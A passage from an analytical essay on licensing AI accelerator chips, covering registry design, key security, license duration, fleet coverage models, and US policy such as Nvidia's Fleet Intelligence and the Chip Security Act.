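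Avellar and Grunewald note that US export filings show how many chips a customer has received over the years, but not how many it still has. Only data centers in the "validated end user" program must keep inventory logs, and they report twice a year. Weekly licenses would update the record for every working chip 52 times a year.

The registry must store each chip's device ID, public key, owner, status, license count, latest nonce, and latest license. Its main rule is that a chip may have only one active license. If the authority runs several servers, they must share one record, or two of them could approve conflicting requests at the same time.

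Applying the rule takes some judgment, because an unexpected request can have an innocent cause.

| Request from "chip 41" | Likely explanation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same nonce again | The license got lost on the way | Send the same file again |
| A new nonce, with the last license not counted | The chip restarted before the license arrived | Issue a new one, since the old one no longer works |
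| A new nonce, long before renewal is due | A restart erased the allowance, or another device has a copy of the key | Issue a limited number, and investigate chips that ask often |
| A lower license count than before | Another device has a copy of the key, or someone reset the counter | Refuse, and inspect the chip |
| More licenses counted than the authority issued | Someone is forging licenses | Refuse, and check whether the authority's key is safe |

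The authority can't refuse every early request. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that 608 H100s at the University of Illinois had 24 memory errors in 146 days that the hardware couldn't correct. Each required a reset or reboot. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 H100s would have about 27 such errors a day. If each reset erased the allowance, as switching off the power does in Petrie's designs, refusing all early requests would leave lawful chips idle every day.

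The authority ends a chip's licenses by changing the chip's status. Petrie would do this when an inspection finds a chip missing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also do it for chips that have moved to a prohibited country, belong to a disallowed user or fall under new export rules. The authority has to verify reports of theft, because a competitor could file a false one to stop someone else's machines. It should keep the records of scrapped chips so that nobody can register an old identity as new.

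### Proof that earlier licenses are gone

Petrie's remedy for stockpiling, signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses, works better with some designs than with others.

In his firmware design, a running chip loads its next license only when its allowance reaches zero. If the chip reports that it has accepted license 12, license 11 has already been used up or lost to a restart. If the authority waits for this report before signing license 13, the owner has the rest of license 12 and all of license 13, which is at most two weeks of work if each license lasts a week.

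The same report proves less on a chip with security blocks, because the blocks can accept a new license before they have used up the last one. Unless the blocks had a built-in maximum allowance, the request would also have to include the remaining allowance, and the authority would sign only if that was low.

Either way, data have to leave the site, which operators of isolated data centers try to avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on further reports, such as on the chip's activity or location. Each additional report gives the authority more information to act on, but the owner also has more information to worry about leaking.

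### Broken chips and their replacements

In Cui and colleagues' records, operators physically replaced six GPUs: four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. Over 11.7 million hours of GPU operation, that is about 0.45 percent a year, or 450 replacements a year in a fleet of 100,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 165 to 980. The GPUs were also busy only about half the time, so chips that train large models around the clock might fail more often.

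Suppose chip 41 receives a one-week license on Monday. On Tuesday, its owner reports it broken and requests a license for its replacement, chip 97. If the authority agrees but chip 41 still works, two licenses are active instead of one. Binding doesn't prevent this, because each license is running on the chip it names. The authority also can't recall the first license.

This overlap does little harm by itself. Even if all 450 reports in a year were false and each gave the owner a full extra week of one chip's work, the total would be less than nine chip-years, compared with the 100,000 chip-years of work the fleet can do in that time.

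The authority should retire chip 41's identity before licensing chip 97. If it left chip 41 in good standing and kept renewing both licenses, each false report would permanently add a chip to the fleet, making 450 extra chips after one year and 2,250 after five. Once chip 41's identity is retired, the authority can license chip 97 immediately, which spares an honest owner a week's wait with negligible downside. If someone later repairs chip 41, it can return to the registry after an inspection.

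An owner could also hide a breakdown so that a smuggled chip with a copy of the broken chip's key could receive the broken chip's licenses. An unusually low failure rate could be a sign of this. If an owner of 100,000 chips reported no breakdowns in a year, the authority would have good reason to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking chip users to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, to check where the chips are. A request for chip 41 would also expose an owner who couldn't produce it in working order.

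### Sold chips

A license tied to a chip remains valid when the chip changes hands. In the firmware design, the seller could hand over saved licenses with the hardware, and the buyer could run the chip without contacting the authority until those licenses ran out. With the combined protocol, a chip unplugged for shipping has no allowance when it powers back on and needs a new license immediately.

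That gives the buyer a reason to report the sale, which current rules often don't do. Avellar and Grunewald describe a sales network with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Under US rules, NVIDIA and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips.

But the chip's signature doesn't show who is submitting the request. A seller could secretly ship an approved chip abroad and keep forwarding its requests, and the registry would show nothing unusual. To catch this, the authority would need inspections or checks on the chip's location.

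### One license for a whole cluster

A data center that licensed each of its 10,000 chips weekly would need 520,000 licenses a year, or 52 if one license covered the whole cluster. No detailed public design for a cluster-wide license is known, but published designs include some of what it would need.

The simplest group license would name "cluster A" and grant every member 10^15 cycles. This would again allow sharing, because the license would work on any chip that can claim to belong to cluster A. A shared total would be worse if each chip counted only its own use. With a license for 10^19 cycles, enough to give 10,000 chips 10^15 each, every chip could use the full 10^19.

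Listing the members' device IDs in the signed text would prevent chips outside the group from using the license. If the authority only wants to sign less often, it can keep a separate license for each chip and use a hash tree. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each license, combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and signs that one. A chip in a cluster of 10,000 would receive its own license and 14 fingerprints, which total less than half a kilobyte, and use them to recompute the signed value. The chip would still reject every other chip's license.

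Hardware could also combine the group into a single device. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one guarantee processor could manage several AI chips in a sealed enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures the size of a rack or larger. The license would name the guarantee processor, which would count the work of all the chips it manages. Ansari warns that such a processor would be a single point of failure.

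Repairs would also become harder. If 0.45 percent of chips need replacing each year, about 28 percent of racks with 72 chips would have at least one failed chip in a year. Someone would then have to either open the sealed rack under supervision, leave the broken chip inside, or replace the whole unit.

For clusters without a common enclosure, Petrie and colleagues describe a way for an operator to prove that all the devices bought for a data center are still networked together. An authority could require this proof before renewing a cluster license, but it couldn't require every chip to respond, because some would be offline. Cui and colleagues found that a server with H100s was available about 99.3 percent of the time. At that rate, about 70 chips in a 10,000-chip cluster would be offline at any moment. A rule that 99 percent must respond would let the owner remove up to 100 chips, unless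 the authority also noticed that the same chips were always missing.

Cluster licenses save paperwork mainly by giving up information about individual chips. The hash tree keeps that information, so it seems the better choice when the number of signatures is the only problem.

### Theft of the authority's key

Every binding works only if nobody but the authority can sign licenses. A thief with the authority's private key could write a license for any device ID and any nonce, and it would pass every check on the chip. The registry would show no sign of this as long as the thief's chips never contacted the authority.

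Nonces limit the damage if an intruder can use the signing machine for a day but can't copy the key. The intruder could sign only for nonces that chips had already generated, whereas without nonces they could sign years of licenses for thousands of chips. This is a reason to combine nonces with the special hardware modules that Petrie recommends for storing the key, which let people use a key without being able to copy it.

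Several parties can also share the power to sign. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, for example, while Petrie and colleagues consider licenses from any one government, from a majority or from all. If there are n parties and a license needs k signatures, a thief needs k keys, and n − k + 1 parties can stop every chip by refusing to sign. For five governments:

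| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that stop all chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures protects better against theft but makes it easier for a few members to block everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this danger for the firmware updates that its proposed chips would need to keep working. A state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign updates and so disable everyone else's. The paper suggests letting a single party extend the old version's lifetime during a disagreement.

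Licenses could have a similar exception, such as a three-day extension signed by one government. But a thief with one key could also sign extensions, so the chip would have to limit how many it accepted in a row.

Petrie's proposal to use separate keys for different batches of chips conflicts with his plan to build the authority's public key into the circuit. The factory prints circuits with masks, a kind of stencil, so the chipmaker would have to alter at least one mask for each batch. Writing the key into antifuses after manufacture would avoid this, but would bring back the risk that a chip gets the wrong key.

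Using a new key for each chip model would cost little, since a new model needs new masks anyway. But a popular model can sell in the millions, and Petrie takes 10,000 chips as the scale of a serious attack. Keeping the number of chips that share a key below that would require over 100 keys for every million chips. The keys would also have to be stored in different places, so that a thief who broke into one vault couldn't take them all.

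A compromise would be to build in one root key, which the authority keeps offline and uses only to approve batch keys. Each license would come with a certificate for its batch key, and the chip would check both signatures. The chip would also need to know its own batch. Theft of the root key would still compromise every batch. Shared signing seems the more practical first defense, because several parties can jointly produce one ordinary signature that the chip checks with a single built-in key.

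### How long a license should last

If the authority wants every chip to keep working through a three-day outage, its refusals can't take effect in less than three days, because a chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection.

The length of each license adds to this delay. Suppose a running chip requests a renewal when it has three days left. If it receives a week's license, it then has ten days left, so it could keep running for three to ten days after a decision to refuse further renewals. With daily licenses requested at the same point, the range would be three to four days.

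| License length | Reserve at renewal | Time until a refusal stops the chip | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 to 2 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 day | 3 days | 3 to 4 days | 3.5 days |
| 7 days | 3 days | 3 to 10 days | 6.5 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 to 14 days | 10.5 days |

It is therefore better to keep a reserve that matches the longest likely outage and top it up with short licenses. This requires more signatures, but a million chips with one daily license each would need only about 12 signatures a second. It doesn't suit chips that count licenses with fuses, because daily licenses would soon use up the fuses.

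A power failure erases the reserve, so the authority could also give each site a few emergency licenses that contain a device ID and a number but no nonce. Five one-day licenses of this kind would restart a chip while the network was down, and would delay the effect of a refusal by at most five days. The chip would need a permanent record of the emergency licenses it had used.

The unit a license is measured in affects how soon a refusal to renew it takes effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that licenses could permit either a number of calculations or a length of time. Cui and colleagues' H100s were busy 41 percent of the time on average. At that rate, enough calculations for a week of constant use would last 17 days, so a refusal would take effect after 17 days instead of the seven it would take with an expiry date.

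Finally, a license shouldn't outlast the decision behind it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that people affected by an AI agent vote regularly on whether it may keep running, with each license expiring at the end of a voting period. A regulator that reviews its approvals every month could similarly give each approval a final date and issue shorter licenses until then. Petrie and colleagues want the interval between their chips' compulsory firmware updates, for example three months, to be adjustable as risks change. An authority could likewise shorten licenses in a crisis, but the change would reach each chip only at its next renewal.

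## How much of the chip fleet licensing reaches

Binding a license to one chip prevents its use on another, which matters only if the other chip requires a license. Accelerators built before licensing began, or by companies that don't participate, run any workload without checking for a license. The value of binding therefore depends on coverage, meaning the share of the fleet's computing power on chips that have a provable identity, enforce licenses and appear in the authority's registry.

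### Three conditions that a chip can meet separately

Nvidia's monitoring service for data center GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, shows that a chip can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. According to Nvidia, the service lists GPUs of the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but cryptographically checks the identity and firmware of only the two newer ones. The inventory can therefore include a Hopper GPU without proof of which chip it is, even though Hopper chips have identity keys. The service both lists Blackwell GPUs and verifies their identity, but they still run without a license.

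The table adds some chips that do not exist yet.

| Chip | Provable identity | Enforces licenses | In the registry | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old accelerator with no identity key | No | No | Perhaps | Runs freely |
| Blackwell GPU in Fleet Intelligence | Yes | No | In Nvidia's inventory | Runs freely |
| Licensed chip whose ID the owner can change | No | Yes | Yes | Runs on other chips' licenses |
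| Licensed chip stolen before registration | Yes | Yes | No | Stays idle if the authority checks requests properly |

The stolen chip in the last row is uncovered but harmless unless someone gets it a license under another chip's name. The estimates below assume that every uncovered chip can run without a license. This assumption makes little difference now because no accelerator in use is known to enforce licenses, and coverage is zero.

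### Diverted chips at different levels of coverage

Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 equally powerful chips, licensing covers 70 percent of them, and 100,000 chips end up with people who should not have them.

Without binding, all 100,000 diverted chips run, because the covered ones accept copies of a single license and the others need no license. With binding, the covered chips stop when their allowances run out. If the diverted chips are a random sample of the fleet, about 70,000 are covered and the other 30,000 keep running. But the fleet has 300,000 uncovered chips, so buyers who look for those can fill their whole order with them, in which case binding stops none of the diverted chips.

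```
N = chips in the fleet    D = diverted chips    c = coverage

running, random diversion:       (1 − c) × D
running, selective diversion:    at most the smaller of D and (1 − c) × N
```

| Coverage | Running without binding | With binding, random diversion | With binding, selective diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 100,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
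| 95% | 100,000 | 5,000 | at most 50,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 1,000 | at most 10,000 |

Each additional percentage point of licensing coverage helps if chips are diverted at random, but if buyers seek out uncovered chips, more coverage makes no difference until it passes 90 percent, when fewer than 100,000 uncovered chips remain.

Real diversion is probably closer to the selective case. Coverage would depend on a chip's model and year of manufacture, which any buyer can look up. Organized smugglers could therefore order uncovered models, though thieves who steal a truckload would get whatever was in it. The figures in the last column are still upper bounds, because to reach the one for 95 percent coverage, diverters would have to obtain every uncovered chip in the world, including those that lawful owners want to keep.

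A diversion of 100,000 chips is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *Data Insights* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $25,000 per H100, the difference would buy about 130,000 chips, or about 80,000 if the price includes the rest of each server. The trade data are consistent with smuggling but do not prove it. Chips that have already been smuggled will never need licenses, however many there are.

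Real chips also differ in power, so coverage is measured by computing power rather than number of chips. Epoch AI rates an A100, from the generation before the H100, at just under a third of an H100's power. If the 300,000 uncovered chips in the example were A100s and the rest H100s, coverage would be 88 percent, and a diverter with 100,000 A100s would have the power of about 32,000 H100s.

### How quickly new chips could raise coverage

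A simple model shows how coverage could build up. Suppose that from some starting date every new chip is covered, that no old chip retires, and that the fleet's total computing power doubles every T months. If the fleet starts with power S, it has S × 2^(t/T) after t months. The uncovered part is still S, so:

```
uncovered share = S / (S × 2^(t/T)) = 2^(−t/T)
coverage        = 1 − 2^(−t/T)
```

With a doubling time of 10 months, coverage reaches 50 percent after 10 months, 75 percent after 20 and 90 percent after 33.

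Recent growth has been somewhat faster. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of 8.7 months. Three weeks earlier, it had reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The fleet and quarterly sales can grow at different rates in any one year, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the fleet's growth settles at the same rate because recently sold chips soon make up most of its capacity.

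| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Doubling time | 50% covered | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3× | The 10-month example | 10 months | 10 months | 20 | 33 | 43 |
| 2.5× | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 9.1 months | 9 months | 18 | 30 | 39 |
| 2.6× | Capacity, reported November 2026 | 8.7 months | 9 months | 17 | 29 | 38 |
| 3× | Total stock in 2025 | 7.6 months | 8 months | 15 | 25 | 33 |
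| 3.3× | Total stock since 2022, as of January 2026 | 7.0 months | 7 months | 14 | 23 | 30 |

The higher growth rates in the table come from earlier Epoch AI estimates, which suggests that growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023. It sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but this is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the fleet grew by only 50 percent a year, reaching 90 percent coverage would take much longer, at 68 months.

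The model's timeline begins only after development, for which CNAS allowed 18 months to four years. As Ansari notes, CNAS expected sufficiently wide deployment to take another four years. At 2.6-fold annual growth, coverage would reach about 98 percent in that time. CNAS's deployment estimate is therefore consistent with the model if sufficiently wide deployment meant covering nearly the whole fleet.

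### The chips that remain uncovered

The percentage of chips covered by licensing can rise even while all the uncovered chips still exist. The most recent published total for the world's fleet is 15 million H100 equivalents, from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Eleven months of growth at 2.6-fold a year would bring the total to about 36 million. This is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI's underlying estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

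If every chip sold from now on enforced licenses, coverage would reach 90 percent in the spring or summer of 2029. The fleet would then have the computing power of 360 million H100s, and the uncovered chips, equivalent to 36 million H100s, would work as before. A group that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need less than 0.3 percent of that uncovered computing power. Coverage would have to exceed 99.97 percent to limit that group on its own.

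Binding would still make diversion more expensive by forcing diverters to use old hardware. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an A100 up to 400, but the H100 does about three times as much work, so an A100 needs about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. This efficiency gap grows with each new generation of chips. Uncovered chips would also become scarce on the market if their lawful owners kept them.

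At the current rate, the stock of chips that licensing will never cover grows by a factor of 2.6 for each year that passes before new chips enforce licenses, from about 36 million H100 equivalents to 94 million after one year. Starting earlier with a weaker check might therefore be better than waiting for a strong one, if the weaker check would stop a useful share of diverters. Nobody has published an estimate of that share.

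### Retirement and updates to chips already sold

Old chips do retire, which the model leaves out. If owners scrapped 10 percent of the uncovered stock each year and total computing power still grew 2.6-fold, coverage would reach 90 percent after 26 months instead of 29. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retirements from its totals. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, and that growth makes their retirement nearly irrelevant to the total.

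Coverage depends more on what happens to retired chips than on when they are retired. A chip that a cloud company sells secondhand is still part of the world's fleet. Licensing would also raise the price of chips that need no license, giving their owners a reason to sell rather than scrap them. An authority would want proof that old chips had been destroyed, which is easier to get if they are in the registry.

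A firmware update could help much sooner by making chips already in use check licenses, and Petrie's 2024 design depends on this. If updates covered a fraction f of the old stock, the uncovered share would be (1 − f) × 2^(−t/T), so updating half of the old stock would reduce that share as much as waiting one doubling time. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that, in general, licensing cannot be added to existing chips unless they already have suitable firmware, and that many deployed chips will therefore remain outside licensing for as long as they work.

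Firmware updates are attractive because chip ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An authority could enter most of the fleet in a registry by dealing with these five companies. If they also installed licensing firmware on every chip they owned, and their share stayed the same, coverage would be 71 percent on the first day and 90 percent about 13 months later. This assumes that all their chips can support secure firmware checks, which is unproven, especially for the accelerators that Google and Amazon design.

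However, updates would do little about the chips of greatest concern. An owner planning to divert a chip has no reason to install an update, and the maker can't force one onto a smuggled chip it has no connection to. Updating the five companies' chips would still protect against later theft from their data centers and shrink the supply of uncovered chips on the secondhand market.

### Chipmakers outside the regime

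If only a fraction s of new computing power enforces licenses, coverage after t months is s × (1 − 2^(−t/T)), which cannot exceed s. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60 percent of total computing power, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest comes from Google and Amazon. A regime limited to Nvidia would reach about 54 percent after 29 months, compared with 90 percent if all new chips enforced licenses.

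The other chipmakers are growing too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Diversion was hardly a concern when Google kept these chips in its own data centers, but Google has begun selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

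A license requirement for chip designers would cover more chips than one based on where chips are used. Four of the five designers that Epoch AI tracks are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), and the fifth is Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. If these shares held for new chips, a requirement that applied only in the United States could cover at most 72 percent of the fleet. One that applied everywhere except China could cover about 90 percent. At that level, selective diverters in the example still get all 100,000 chips.

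### Training across old and new hardware

A developer can use covered and uncovered chips together, but the example counts chips as if each diverter had to choose one kind. Training a large model on separate groups of chips used to require fast connections and closely matched hardware. Newer methods need far less communication because each group trains its own copy of the model for a while before the results are combined.

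*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026, cites experiments by Ryabinin and Douillard and their colleagues in which different types of chips worked on one model without worsening the result. An evader could therefore train openly on new, tracked chips and add older, unregistered ones to push the run past a legal limit on training computation. The advantage would be that the authority could not see the added computation. The paper did not simulate such a mixture, and it says that mixed hardware would not have outperformed uniform hardware in the cases it did simulate.

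A license that meters a chip accurately can't establish how large a training run is, because the run may also use chips that licensing doesn't cover. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and licenses for a developer's covered chips permit 7 × 10^24, so the authority sees a run well below the limit. In the paper's simulator, 112 of Nvidia's GH200 chips can contribute about 3.4 × 10^24 operations over two years, even when spread over seven sites with ordinary internet connections. If the developer had that many uncovered chips and could add their work at no further loss, the run would pass the limit without exceeding any license.

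Uncovered chips alone can also be enough to train a large model. In the simulator, matching the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, takes 625 sites with 50 A100s each, or 31,250 in total. Epoch AI's sales data show about 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023. These make up less than 2 percent of the world total in January 2026, so licensing could cover 98 percent of the fleet and still leave all of them uncovered. The A100 is often the best choice for an evader because it is cheap and has a lot of memory for its speed.

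These numbers come from a model fitted to much smaller experiments, with at most 16 groups of chips. By the paper's own adjustment, the simulated Llama-sized run would be only as good as a well-planned run with about a third of the computation. An evader would also need staff at hundreds of sites for about two years, and any of them could report the operation.

Under one proposed countermeasure, covered chips could exchange data at high speed only with a preapproved group. The paper says this would block the communication needed for distributed training. But the training it simulates uses less than 40 megabits per second at each site, so restricting only fast connections might not stop it. To keep covered chips from working with uncovered ones, the restriction would also have to limit slow traffic through the host, but chips need that traffic for ordinary jobs.

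### What Nvidia's tracking tool covers

As of December 2026, existing practice is much closer to an inventory than to licensing. On November 30, Nvidia said that its Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement applies to certain providers that specialize in AI computing. The tool is meant to verify which chips these providers have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

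Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and closely related H200s sold by the end of 2024, so 100,000 monitored GPUs would equal less than 3 percent of those alone. Even if each monitored GPU had the power of three H100s, they would provide only 2 percent of the world's computing power in January 2026 and less than 1 percent of the extrapolated total in December. The new requirement will raise the share, but Nvidia has not announced by how much, and the requirement does not cover the five American companies that own most of the fleet.

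Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the server that sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. It is read-only. It collects temperatures, errors and usage, and runs a daily attestation check on the newer GPU generations. It doesn't change the server's settings, issue licenses or stop chips. Owners can choose not to install it, and can remove it if they do.

If Nvidia knows it sold a chip to a provider that must use the tool, a missing report would be a reason to investigate, which helps against providers whose chips disappear. But a provider that kept the program running on an owner-controlled server might try to falsify what it sends. Nvidia explains in its description how the service checks a GPU's identity, but not how it determines the GPU's location.

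Still, the tool could supply two of the three conditions for coverage, an inventory and verified identities. An authority that wanted to license Blackwell chips would then mainly lack enforcement, which is the hardest of the three to add.

### The Chip Security Act and Foster's plan

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would extend tracking to exported AI chips generally by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Maggie Eastland reported in Bloomberg on December 4, 2026, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good, but it was not yet law. The Korea Times had reported in November that the Trump administration was discussing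 the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

For evidence, the Act allows companies to rely on site inspections, sworn statements or signals that a chip sends when it connects, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found in September that they were also the cheapest. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

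None of this would stop a diverted chip from working. Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks generally detect violations, and enforcement has to follow separately. The Act would also apply only to exports. If about 28 percent of new computing power keeps going to other countries, and some of that is Chinese chips, the Act could bring only about a quarter of new capacity under tracking.

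Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and keep them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored, includes only the tracking. Infobae reports that Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

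That would be the first US bill to require something like a compute license, but Foster has not published any text. If the law required only that a chip check for a valid license, a chipmaker could comply with a bearer license, so the rules would have to require binding as well. They would also have to specify which chips need a license. A requirement for new exports alone would not cover the domestic fleet or any chip already sold.

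### Objections that could keep coverage low

The chip industry objects that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replied that nobody can validate a technology at that scale before deploying it. It pointed out that Nvidia had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on H100s. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account.

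Nvidia's announcement in November has weakened the objection to tracking, but the objection remains much stronger against licensing. A working location check on an H100 does not show that the same chip could enforce a license against its owner. Errors in licensing are also more disruptive, because a failed license check stops a data center, while a failed location check only requires an auditor to ask a question. It would be reasonable to test licensing on a few thousand chips with a cooperative owner before requiring it of anyone.

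China objects to foreign control of the chips it uses. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, but it could hardly deny that a chip has a kill switch if the chip stops when a foreign authority withholds a license. Defenders of licensing can answer that the mechanism would be public and open to outside inspection, and that a license check needs no hidden channel for commands or data. This is a fair answer to the fear of spying, but not to an objection to the off-switch itself. A government with that objection would have good reason to prefer Huawei's chips.

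Other states have similar reasons for concern. Ansari counts sovereignty concerns among the main threats to compute governance. A country that runs its hospitals, banks or armed forces on imported accelerators would give the licensing authority power over those services. Shared signing by several governments would limit that power. So would letting chips run a baseline set of computations without a license, though people who divert chips could run those computations too.

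These concessions could raise coverage by persuading more countries to accept licensed chips, while a regime without them might apply strict rules to a smaller part of the fleet. No one knows how many countries would join on which terms. Ansari warns that there is limited time to find out, because hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He expects that concentration to decline over roughly the same years it would take to develop the hardware.
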